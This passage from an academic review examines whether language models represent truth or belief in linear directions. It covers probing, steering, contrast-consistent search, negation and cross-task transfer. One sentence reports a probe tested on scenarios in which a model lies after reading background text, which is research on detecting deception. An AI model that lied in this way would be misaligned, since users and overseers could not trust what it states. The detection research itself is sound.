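| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These are large effects for directions that mostly came from sentences about cities or numbers. Their size depended heavily on the fitting method. Logistic regression on cities and their negations gave effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in the 13B model, although the probes were about equally accurate on translations.

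The bottom row is a problem for this case because its direction was fitted to likely and unlikely text rather than to true and false statements. In the 13B model, it still changed the verdict on false statements about as much as the "larger than" direction did. Marks and Tegmark point to the correlation of 0.95 between likelihood and truth on translations, which makes a push towards "likely" hard to distinguish from a push towards "true". The row for cities and their negations is better evidence, because likelihood favours the true sentences in one half of that training data and the false ones in the other. Averaging over both halves removes much of the effect of likelihood.

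More accurate probes also did not always have larger effects. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the 13B probe more accurate on translations but cut its effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. In the 70B model, the direction learned from statements about cities and their negations had a strong effect even though the probe classified statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not explain either result.

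### Information, use and error

The intervention matters because a probe's accuracy shows only that the activations carry information about truth. For activations to represent a property, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) also requires that the model use this information and that the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding was writing about properties of language, though, such as whether a noun is plural.

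Levinstein and Herrmann explain why a probe may resemble the nephew who reverses his uncle's stock tips. Training penalises the probe for inaccurate probabilities, so it learns to make the most accurate forecast it can from whatever information it finds. Nothing makes that forecast match the model's own confidence, so a reading of 0.9 need not mean the model is 90% sure.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error needs to be a separate condition. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or a failure by itself. The possibility of error still matters when researchers score a probe. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia,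 a perfect belief probe will label that sentence true, and the researchers will count the model's mistake as the probe's.

It is much easier to test whether a model uses a representation of grammar than whether it uses a representation of belief. After "People", a model should predict "are", and if a researcher edits the activation from plural to singular, it should predict "is". A belief has no such fixed effect. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the belief.

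Marks and Tegmark's experiment is closer to the grammar test. It shows that the direction affects whether a model labels a sentence TRUE or FALSE, but not that the model would use the same direction when giving advice about the rain. A stronger test would be to change the model's beliefs in this way and check whether its decisions change sensibly in tasks that never mention truth.

Newer models show the same gap between reading and steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a series of directions from one designed to classify well to the difference of means. They compared how well each direction steered the model, setting the strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness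 or sentiment), the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that classified best.

When an accurate probe's direction fails to steer a model, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use truth, because the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers and truth raises both equally, but the second also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A good probe mostly ignores the second number, so a push along the probe's direction changes mainly the first and leaves out nearly half of what distinguishes a true statement inside the model.

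Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes between models, using a linear map fitted only on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. This suggests that models from different companies arrange these concepts in similar ways, though it doesn't show that their representations are identical. Steering transferred less well in 11 of 12 comparisons.

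### Why predicting text would teach a model to track truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model trained only to predict the next token could learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second. This is a more precise version of Azaria and Mitchell's idea that judging whether the last sentence is true helps a model predict the next one.

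Their evidence from real text is modest. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice that. But the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the writer was truthful, so an accurate report that a planned strike never took place would count as a false event.

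The theory is easier to understand in the paper's artificial language. Each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise.

A model that ignores the first pair can't do better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain after a true one and spread its bets after a false one. If there are very many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction error by

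H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is greatest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits, but the models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained still learned to check.

The simplest model does this by cancellation. It recalls the attribute that it expects for the subject and subtracts the one it finds. Leaving out some terms, the result is

r = u(expected) − u(found)

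where u is the list of numbers that stands for an attribute. After "capital of France", "Paris", r is zero. After "capital of France", "Rome", it isn't. The model then rescales the whole activation to a standard length. A true pair leaves less behind, so the rescaling enlarges the rest of the activation, including the prediction for the second attribute, and the model becomes more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe at the first attribute can separate true from false in this model only because of the rescaling.

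A one-layer model trained with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99 memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training text. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and quite suddenly. At roughly the same time, the model stopped confidently giving the correct attribute after a false pair. Small but more ordinary transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases.

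Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of these English models on a single kind of fact, such as where people work, and left open whether a direction learned from one kind would work for another. Their account therefore explains why a model would learn a truth direction, but not why it would learn only one. A shared direction would be useful because an unreliable text can be wrong about more than one subject, but that doesn't show that training produces one. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes to a truth direction, and they don't expect it to operate unchanged in large models.

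In this account, a statement is "true" if it agrees with most of the training text on its subject. If most of that text repeated a misconception, the same process would put the misconception on the true side of the direction.

The account also predicts that context will affect answers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with sentences about which languages people speak. The model assigned the correct answer in a third sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 and added it to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences, so the model evidently still had access to it.

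That makes the drop hard to interpret as a loss of belief. A model can predict that an unreliable author will make another mistake without making the mistake itself. Probe scores are also hard to interpret, because a probe could be detecting the truth of the current sentence or of the text around it. In the artificial language, a probe at the second subject detects whether the *first* pair was true, since the second attribute hasn't appeared yet. If large models do something similar, a probe might give a true sentence a low score because the sentences before it were false. Probe readings could then depend on context even if the model has a single truth direction.

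### Testing all four standards

Most of these experiments test accuracy, use or transfer, but Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to the same models. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream, the running activation that each layer adds to, and to individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each select their own information from earlier tokens.

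Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the use standard, since steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. On uniformity, training on diverse data produced truth directions consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate when Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play the basic role of a belief.

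This is the most direct support so far for belief-like representations, but two of the results limit what it shows. The consistent directions came from training on diverse data, so they show that one direction can work across many subjects, but not that a probe trained on a single subject would find it. Moderate coherence is also a weakness in a candidate for belief, because a probe that classifies most individual sentences correctly can still label both a claim and its denial as true. On Davidson's and Lewis's views, a state with enough contradictions of this kind wouldn't be a belief.

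The preference for single heads fits a universal direction less well than it may seem. If some heads represent truth more clearly than the full activation does, a model could represent truth well even if a probe on the whole layer reads it badly. Some probes would then fail to transfer because they were applied to the wrong component.

### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

There is also an argument that no probe could ever be right about everything. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, asks what a truth probe should output for this sentence:

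"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

No probe can correctly classify the sentence "The probe outputs FALSE for this sentence." If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it outputs FALSE, the sentence is true. This applies to any probe, regardless of whether it is linear or how it was trained, and to any language that can describe the probe's output, as English can. Alfred Tarski proved a similar result for formal languages, showing that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own complete definition of truth.

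Scores between 0 and 1 help with the simplest case. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it should also have the score 1 − x, so x = 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and otherwise it is false and should score 0.

Jansma tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 examples. The scores were erratic, although the probe correctly handled a harmless self-referring sentence, "This sentence is written in English".

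The argument rules out a perfect truth detector, but hardly any defenders of a universal truth direction need one. Marks and Tegmark's claim covers plain factual statements, and a direction could classify all of those correctly while failing on sentences about its own score. People have the same trouble with "You do not believe this sentence", yet we still credit them with beliefs about Paris. A belief probe also differs from a truth detector because it should report what the model takes to be true, even when the model is wrong. Jansma accepts that truth probes are useful and compares them to mathematics, which has continued successfully despite Tarski's result.

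The same probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and all its errors were on arithmetic statements such as "five times seven is thirty-five". These errors are stronger evidence against universality than the paradoxes are, because a universal truth direction has to cover multiplication but not paradoxes.

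## Negated sentences

Adding "not" is about the smallest edit that reverses a sentence's truth, and negation was the first test that truth probes clearly failed. Levinstein and Herrmann began with negation when they checked whether two early kinds of probe worked beyond their training data, and both kinds failed, for different reasons.

### Probes trained on plain statements

Levinstein and Herrmann first rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network trained on labelled statements, for Meta's 60-layer model LLaMA 30b. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities to the six original topics. They left the test topic out of training, fitted ten probes for each topic and layer, and kept the best. These probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts and 72–77% accurate on companies.

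Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements in those two sets. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 50%. When the probes did badly, they trained new ones on all the affirmative statements, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on the negations from the set not being tested. The table gives the accuracy of the original and new probes.

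| Test set | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts, affirmative training only | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts, training with other negations | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated companies, affirmative training only | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Negated companies, training with other negations | 57% | 63% | 60% |

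A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong on every fact whose affirmative version it had classified correctly. A probe that called every negated sentence false would have scored about 50%. The probes scored between these two figures, at 37–41%, so they tended to give a negated sentence the same label as its affirmative version, but not always. The company results are less clear. On the 550 negated company statements, a probe that guessed at random would usually score within four points of 50%. One of the three scores is below that range and one is above it.

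Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that goes along with truth in the training data. They list eleven candidates, which fall into three groups:

- The sentence is true and also contains no negation, is in the style of Wikipedia, is easy to verify online, is verifiable at all, is socially acceptable to assert, or is commonly believed.
- The sentence is either true or else asserted in textbooks, believed by most Westerners, or ambiguous.
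- The scientific community accepts the sentence, or some particular person believes it.

A probe that tracked any of these properties would have done well on the original test sets. This is partly because researchers can train only on sentences whose truth value they are sure of, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Nearly all the true sentences that remain are also verifiable and widely accepted. Adding negations to the training data rules out one of the properties the probe might be tracking, but leaves most of the others.

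The first candidate, "true and contains no negation", can't be the whole explanation, though. A probe that tracked it would classify every negated sentence as false and score 50%, but the scores on negated facts were clearly lower.

Training on negations barely helped in the second round, but this is weaker evidence against a shared truth direction than it seems. The 550 company negations made up only about 3% of the training data for the probes tested on negated facts, so a probe could get nearly all of those negations wrong and still fit its training data well.

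### A search without labels

The second kind of probe was the one Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, which they call contrast-consistent search (CCS). It needs no labels, only pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. CCS looks for a probe whose scores p minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

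The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. A probe could achieve that by giving every sentence 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises this. The table shows how this works for a single pair.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
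| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The last row shows the mistake a labelled probe makes when it ignores "not", which CCS penalises heavily. The second and third rows show why CCS scores don't measure a model's confidence. Even if the model were only 60% sure of a statement, the probe would get a better total by reporting 99%. CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Researchers choose the end that gives the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe's accuracy can't fall below 50%.

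A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also has a total loss of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalising the two groups separately, subtracting each group's average activation and dividing by its standard deviation. This was supposed to hide which sentences contained a negation.

The precaution failed when Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, using the scientific facts, the company statements and their negations. At the three layers they report, the probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50–57% accurate. The last-layer probe separated sentences by negation, with an average score of 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. About half of each group was true, so a good truth probe would have averaged about 0.5 on both. At layer 52 the averages were 0.389 and 0.601,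 so that probe had found something other than negation, but it was no more useful for telling true from false.

Subtracting the averages stops a linear probe from separating the groups by a constant difference, but the probes in these results were small neural networks, which can use subtler differences. Negation is also a prominent feature in the activations of newer models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that a negation direction extracted from English text works in four languages. Adding it made affirmative sentences behave as negated ones in 48–100% of cases, and removing it had the opposite effect in 77–99%.

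CCS can work when the pairs are better. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it on nine datasets in Llama-2-7B, with 30 random starting points for each. Its accuracy averaged 99% on statements about cities but only 48–59% on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. The strongest contrast between COPA's paired answers was whether they described something pleasant, and the second strongest predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

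Schouten and Bloem also tested each loss separately. On cities, number comparisons and translations, the confidence loss gave 96–100% accuracy, and the consistency loss only 64–70%. The logical constraint that motivated the method therefore contributes less to its accuracy than the term meant to prevent a trivial solution. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions in well-designed pairs, but when a pair consists of a sentence and its negation, the probe could instead pick up the presence of "not".

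Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better normalisation would be enough, because many properties besides truth obey the same logic. Let B stand for "x is commonly believed". Then for any x,

Pr(x and B) + Pr(not x, or not B) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass the consistency test perfectly. CCS may still find the right property in practice, and on the city statements it evidently found one that matched truth almost perfectly.

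### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. In their account, true and false statements separate in a plane, and one direction in that plane works for both kinds of sentence. They model the activation a of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity. The number τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false statements whatever their polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but with true and false swapped for negated statements.

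The product τp is +1 when the claim without "not" is true. It is +1 both for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. The polarity-sensitive direction therefore tracks whether the claim without "not" is true, and the general direction tracks whether the whole sentence is true.

Suppose the two directions are at right angles, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5), and μ is zero. The true affirmative statements are then at (1, 1.5) and the false ones at (−1, −1.5). A difference-of-means probe trained only on these has the direction (2, 3). Halving this to (1, 1.5) doesn't change how the probe ranks statements. A statement's score is the sum of its first coordinate times the probe's first and its second times the probe's second.

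| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Affirmative probe (1, 1.5) | General direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets the first two statements right and both negated ones wrong, so its AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The general direction gets all four right.

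The reversal depends on the lengths of the two directions. The affirmative probe gives a true negated statement the score

|t_G|² − |t_P|² = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25

If t_G were the longer one, the score would be positive and the same probe would transfer perfectly to negations. If the lengths were equal, the score would be 0 and the probe would be useless on negations. Under a single model of the activations, a probe can therefore succeed, perform at chance or give inverted readings.

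To find the general direction, a researcher can compute the difference of means separately for each polarity and average the two. Here the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), so the polarity-sensitive part cancels and the average is (2, 0). If a difference-of-means probe is instead trained on a mixture of both polarities, it ranks negated statements correctly in this example only if they make up more than about 28% of the training data. With 3%, as in the test on negated facts, it would still rank false negated statements above true ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's neural networks could have learned a more flexible rule, so the calculation doesn't directly predict their scores, but it shows that adding a few negations may help very little.

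Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on short affirmative and negated statements, and it separated true from false ones with 94% accuracy. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which the model lies after reading background text, and report an accuracy of 93.8%, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. In an early version of the experiment, their classifier reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

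*Truth is Universal* uses "universal" partly to mean that the same plane appears in different models, including Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B. It is less clear whether the plane covers every kind of sentence, because the training statements were simple, covered a limited number of topics and all ended in a full stop. In an online summary of the paper, Bürger lists three open problems: longer contexts, a wider variety of statements, and working out whether the model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

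The third problem is that the formula requires p to be +1 or −1, and it isn't obvious which value suits "Hardly anyone visited Paris". "No one visited Paris" is also a problem, at least for a related account in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026). On that account, a model compares two sentences by checking whether they describe the same event and, if so, whether they have the same polarity (both affirm it or both deny it). Given "John visited Paris", "No one visited Paris" is false, but the account classifies it as neither confirmed nor refuted because the subjects differ.

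A reader of Bürger's summary asked whether the general direction was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of narrower ones that might diverge in French text, for example. Bürger replied that the experiments couldn't rule out a mixture, but that the direction had worked on unseen topics, on unseen types of statement and after other final punctuation marks. This suggests that joint training did more than add up two unrelated signals, since such a sum would not be expected to keep working on new kinds of sentence.

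### How many directions truth needs

The lengths of the two directions change across a model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations at layer 7, while the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated.

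By the formula, this would explain why their affirmative probe gave inverted readings on negated city sentences in the early layers but not in the middle ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transitional stage in the computation. That makes sense, since a model plausibly has to work out whether Paris is in France before it can judge "Paris is not in France".

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, close to the −0.38 in the worked example.

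Vicidomini then looked for the strongest direction in the differences between true and false sentences, both affirmative and negated, without using any labels for negation. It was almost identical to the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine 0.959) and had little overlap with the general one (cosine 0.157). A researcher who takes the strongest truth-related direction in such a model will therefore usually get the one that reverses when sentences are negated.

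Within a single polarity, a second direction added nothing. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, and a combination of two had 0.931. But a full linear probe, which can use all the numbers in the activation, did better than the single direction, and its lead depended on the material:

| Material | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
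| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, a set with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini argues that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. The model gave the right answer for only 32% of the 200 CounterFact statements it was prompted to complete. In these three rows, though, the gap grows by just 0.011 between the common and the obscure facts, and one of those two sets has only 45 pairs. Mixing different kinds of material has a far larger effect, which suggests that the best direction varies with subject as well as polarity, so two is the right number of dimensions for some sets of short statements but isn't a fixed property of a model.

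Where researchers read the activation also affects the count. Vicidomini read it at the full stop. Without a full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the average gap between the full probe and the single direction shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes this to the probe detecting the identity of the word. Levinstein and Herrmann read their activations at the word before the full stop. That word is often the same in a sentence and its negation, which could have made their probes more likely to classify both the same way. However, they found in early tests that the choice of token made little difference.

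### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

Levinstein and Herrmann attributed probes' failures on negated sentences to the probes themselves, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute them to the models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

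| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Transfer improved with the general ability of the model. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the kind of probe also made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough and that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth. To check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. The AUROC on animal statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

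The trend is interesting, but a threshold of 0.5 is very low for a claim about consistency, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. The agreement between the four kinds of probe is also weaker evidence than it seems. All four were trained only on affirmative statements, which in the worked example contain no information about how to separate the two directions. If every probe fails on negations, the training data may be the cause, and the model may still have a general truth direction.

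Llama-2-7B seems to be a case of this. It failed on all six topics, including cities, yet Schouten and Bloem found three directions at right angles in Llama-2 using affirmative and negated city statements. One separated true sentences from false ones, one tracked the truth of the claim without "not", and one tracked the presence of "not". The even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B also has a general direction that works on negated facts. As models become more capable, the general direction may therefore strengthen relative to the polarity-sensitive one.

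The choice of layer may also explain some of the trend. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. The formula predicts an AUROC near 0.5 there, so success on four of six topics is roughly what one might expect. A probe on a deeper layer would probably have transferred better.

For models in which researchers have found a general direction, the poor-probe reading best explains the failure on negations. Probes trained on both polarities also work on statements unlike their training data, as we would expect if that reading is right. Bürger's tests on new topics and types of statement support this, as does another experiment by Bao and colleagues. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or".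 All the probes beat chance, though on three topics they did worse with "or". *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for the general direction in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, on both affirmative and negated statements.

The context-bound reading has little support here. It would require the model to treat the claim that Paris is in France as true while processing one sentence, and to stop doing so while processing its negation. The polarity-sensitive direction is evidence against this, because it classifies the inner claim the same way in both sentences. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences that relies on this direction misclassifies the negated sentence as a whole, although it classifies the claim inside it correctly.

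The absent-belief reading is harder to dismiss for LLaMA 30b. Levinstein and Herrmann used its last layers, by which point the model had had ample time to process the negation, yet their jointly trained probes still scored only 53–63%. The low scores could be due to the small share of negations in training or to the model handling negation badly. Telling these apart would require both a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and the model's own answers to negated questions. If the balanced probe failed and the answers were also wrong, the model probably had no stable belief about the negated sentences, even if it had one about the plain facts.

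*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* provides evidence from interventions that newer models use polarity when they answer. The experiments located one part of the activations that encodes whether two sentences describe the same event and another that encodes whether their polarity agrees. Changing both parts together produced the intended answer more reliably than changing either alone, and the polarity part also worked for other ways of phrasing a negation. But its effect was not reliably the same when the sentences described different events, so the experiments did not establish a code that is independent of context. They also covered only two models, and they tested reasoning from one sentence to another rather than judging whether a negated sentence is true of the world.

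## New tasks, harder questions and reworded sentences

A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences usually handles negation. If tasks differed in the same way as affirmative and negated sentences do, a probe trained on several tasks should handle a new one. Researchers at Apple tested this in 2025 and found that such probes mostly didn't generalize to new tasks.

### Seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, collected answers from three small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) on seven question datasets. NQ and SimpleQA ask about general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD add a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains easier arithmetic word problems, and GSM8K contains harder ones. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic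 regression to the activation at the token that ends the answer, then applied it to the other six.

Probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. Transfer between most other pairs of datasets was much worse, and the biology and arithmetic probes were largely isolated. The main results come from Qwen's last layer, but results were similar at a layer three-quarters of the way through and in the other two models.

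The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, though it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer.

Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which pay a penalty for the total size of their weights:

penalty = λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₅₈₄|)

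Making the probes sparse sets most of their 3,584 weights to exactly zero without reducing their accuracy. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their active dimensions, while the TriviaQA and NQ probes shared over 30%.

"Orthogonal" somewhat overstates these results. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 have a good deal in common, though what they share may not be truth. The small overlap between sparse probes is also weak evidence of orthogonality. When several dimensions carry the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

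The attempts to combine tasks are more convincing:

- A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than that task's own probe.
- A weighted sum of the other six directions also fell short, even though the researchers chose the weights using labelled examples from the seventh task.
- A set of 16 small neural networks, with a gate that chose among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

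The weighted sum is the most informative of these because it should have found the best direction for the seventh task if that direction had been a combination of the directions for the other six.

With their default cutoff, probes trained on six tasks accepted 52% of the right answers on the seventh and 34% of the wrong ones. Setting the cutoff more cautiously lowered these rates to 24% and 9%.

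A probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the separate probes, and so did the sum of the seven directions. This result fits a shared component as well as it fits seven unrelated signals. Azizian and colleagues take it as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But directions that overlap because they point the same way don't interfere, since adding two identical directions gives the same direction with a greater length.

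They also suggest that probes fail because each task's activations form a separate cluster, but that can't be the whole explanation. If all of a task's activations moved by the same amount, only the cutoff would be wrong, and the AUROC would stay the same.

Other work supports the general pattern, but not in every case. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, had already found that probes for a model's errors transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared three models on three datasets, using a baseline that always guesses the more common label. Llama's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 on the others. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than the baseline on average when tested on datasets they weren't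 trained on. Whether a probe transfers between tasks seems to depend partly on the model.

### Correct answers and believed answers

Azizian and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Poulis and colleagues distinguish this from their own subject, the truth of statements the model reads. The distinction matters for belief because a model can believe a wrong answer.

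If a model sincerely answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, it believes all 100 answers, so a perfect probe for belief would label every one of them true. That probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting correctness, because it would give right and wrong answers the same score. A probe that predicts correctness well must be using information besides whether the model believes its answer.

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct could be using the strength of the model's belief. If the model is 95% sure of its right answers and 60% sure of its wrong ones, a probe for confidence would predict correctness very well. But a probe for anything else that makes mistakes likely would also work, and what makes mistakes likely varies by task. A biology question may be hard because it concerns a rare protein, and a word problem because it takes six steps. The directions for "rare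 subject" and "many steps" could easily be at right angles in a model that encodes all its beliefs in the same way. Failed transfer between correctness probes is therefore poor evidence against stable belief, and successful transfer would be only modest evidence for it.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a correctness probe can miss. The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions. It answered 3,506 correctly, and they divided its errors into two groups. In an associated error, the model draws on something it has learned about the subject. For example, it might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because many texts mention the two together. In an unassociated error, the subject's name has little influence on the answer.

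To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers stopped attention from carrying information from the subject's name to the last token. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.48–0.69.

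The detectors do worst on associated errors, which are the more plausible candidates for false beliefs. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. Detecting familiarity alone would help a probe predict correctness a lot, because the model answered 5% of questions correctly in the group with the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 52% in the group with the most-viewed.

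The sorting method selects errors that depend on the subject's name, so associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers to some extent. But the same pattern appeared in the size of activations at the subject's name, which the sorting didn't use. These activations were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and about 5% smaller for unassociated errors in the middle layers.

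Probes can sometimes catch confident mistakes, though. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with the models' confidence on the half of each dataset where the models were surest. On TruthfulQA, the models got 39% of these items wrong, and the probes' AUROC exceeded that of the models' confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers fitted the probes. The models may have held the right answer while repeating a popular misconception, or the probes may have learned what popular misconceptions sound like.

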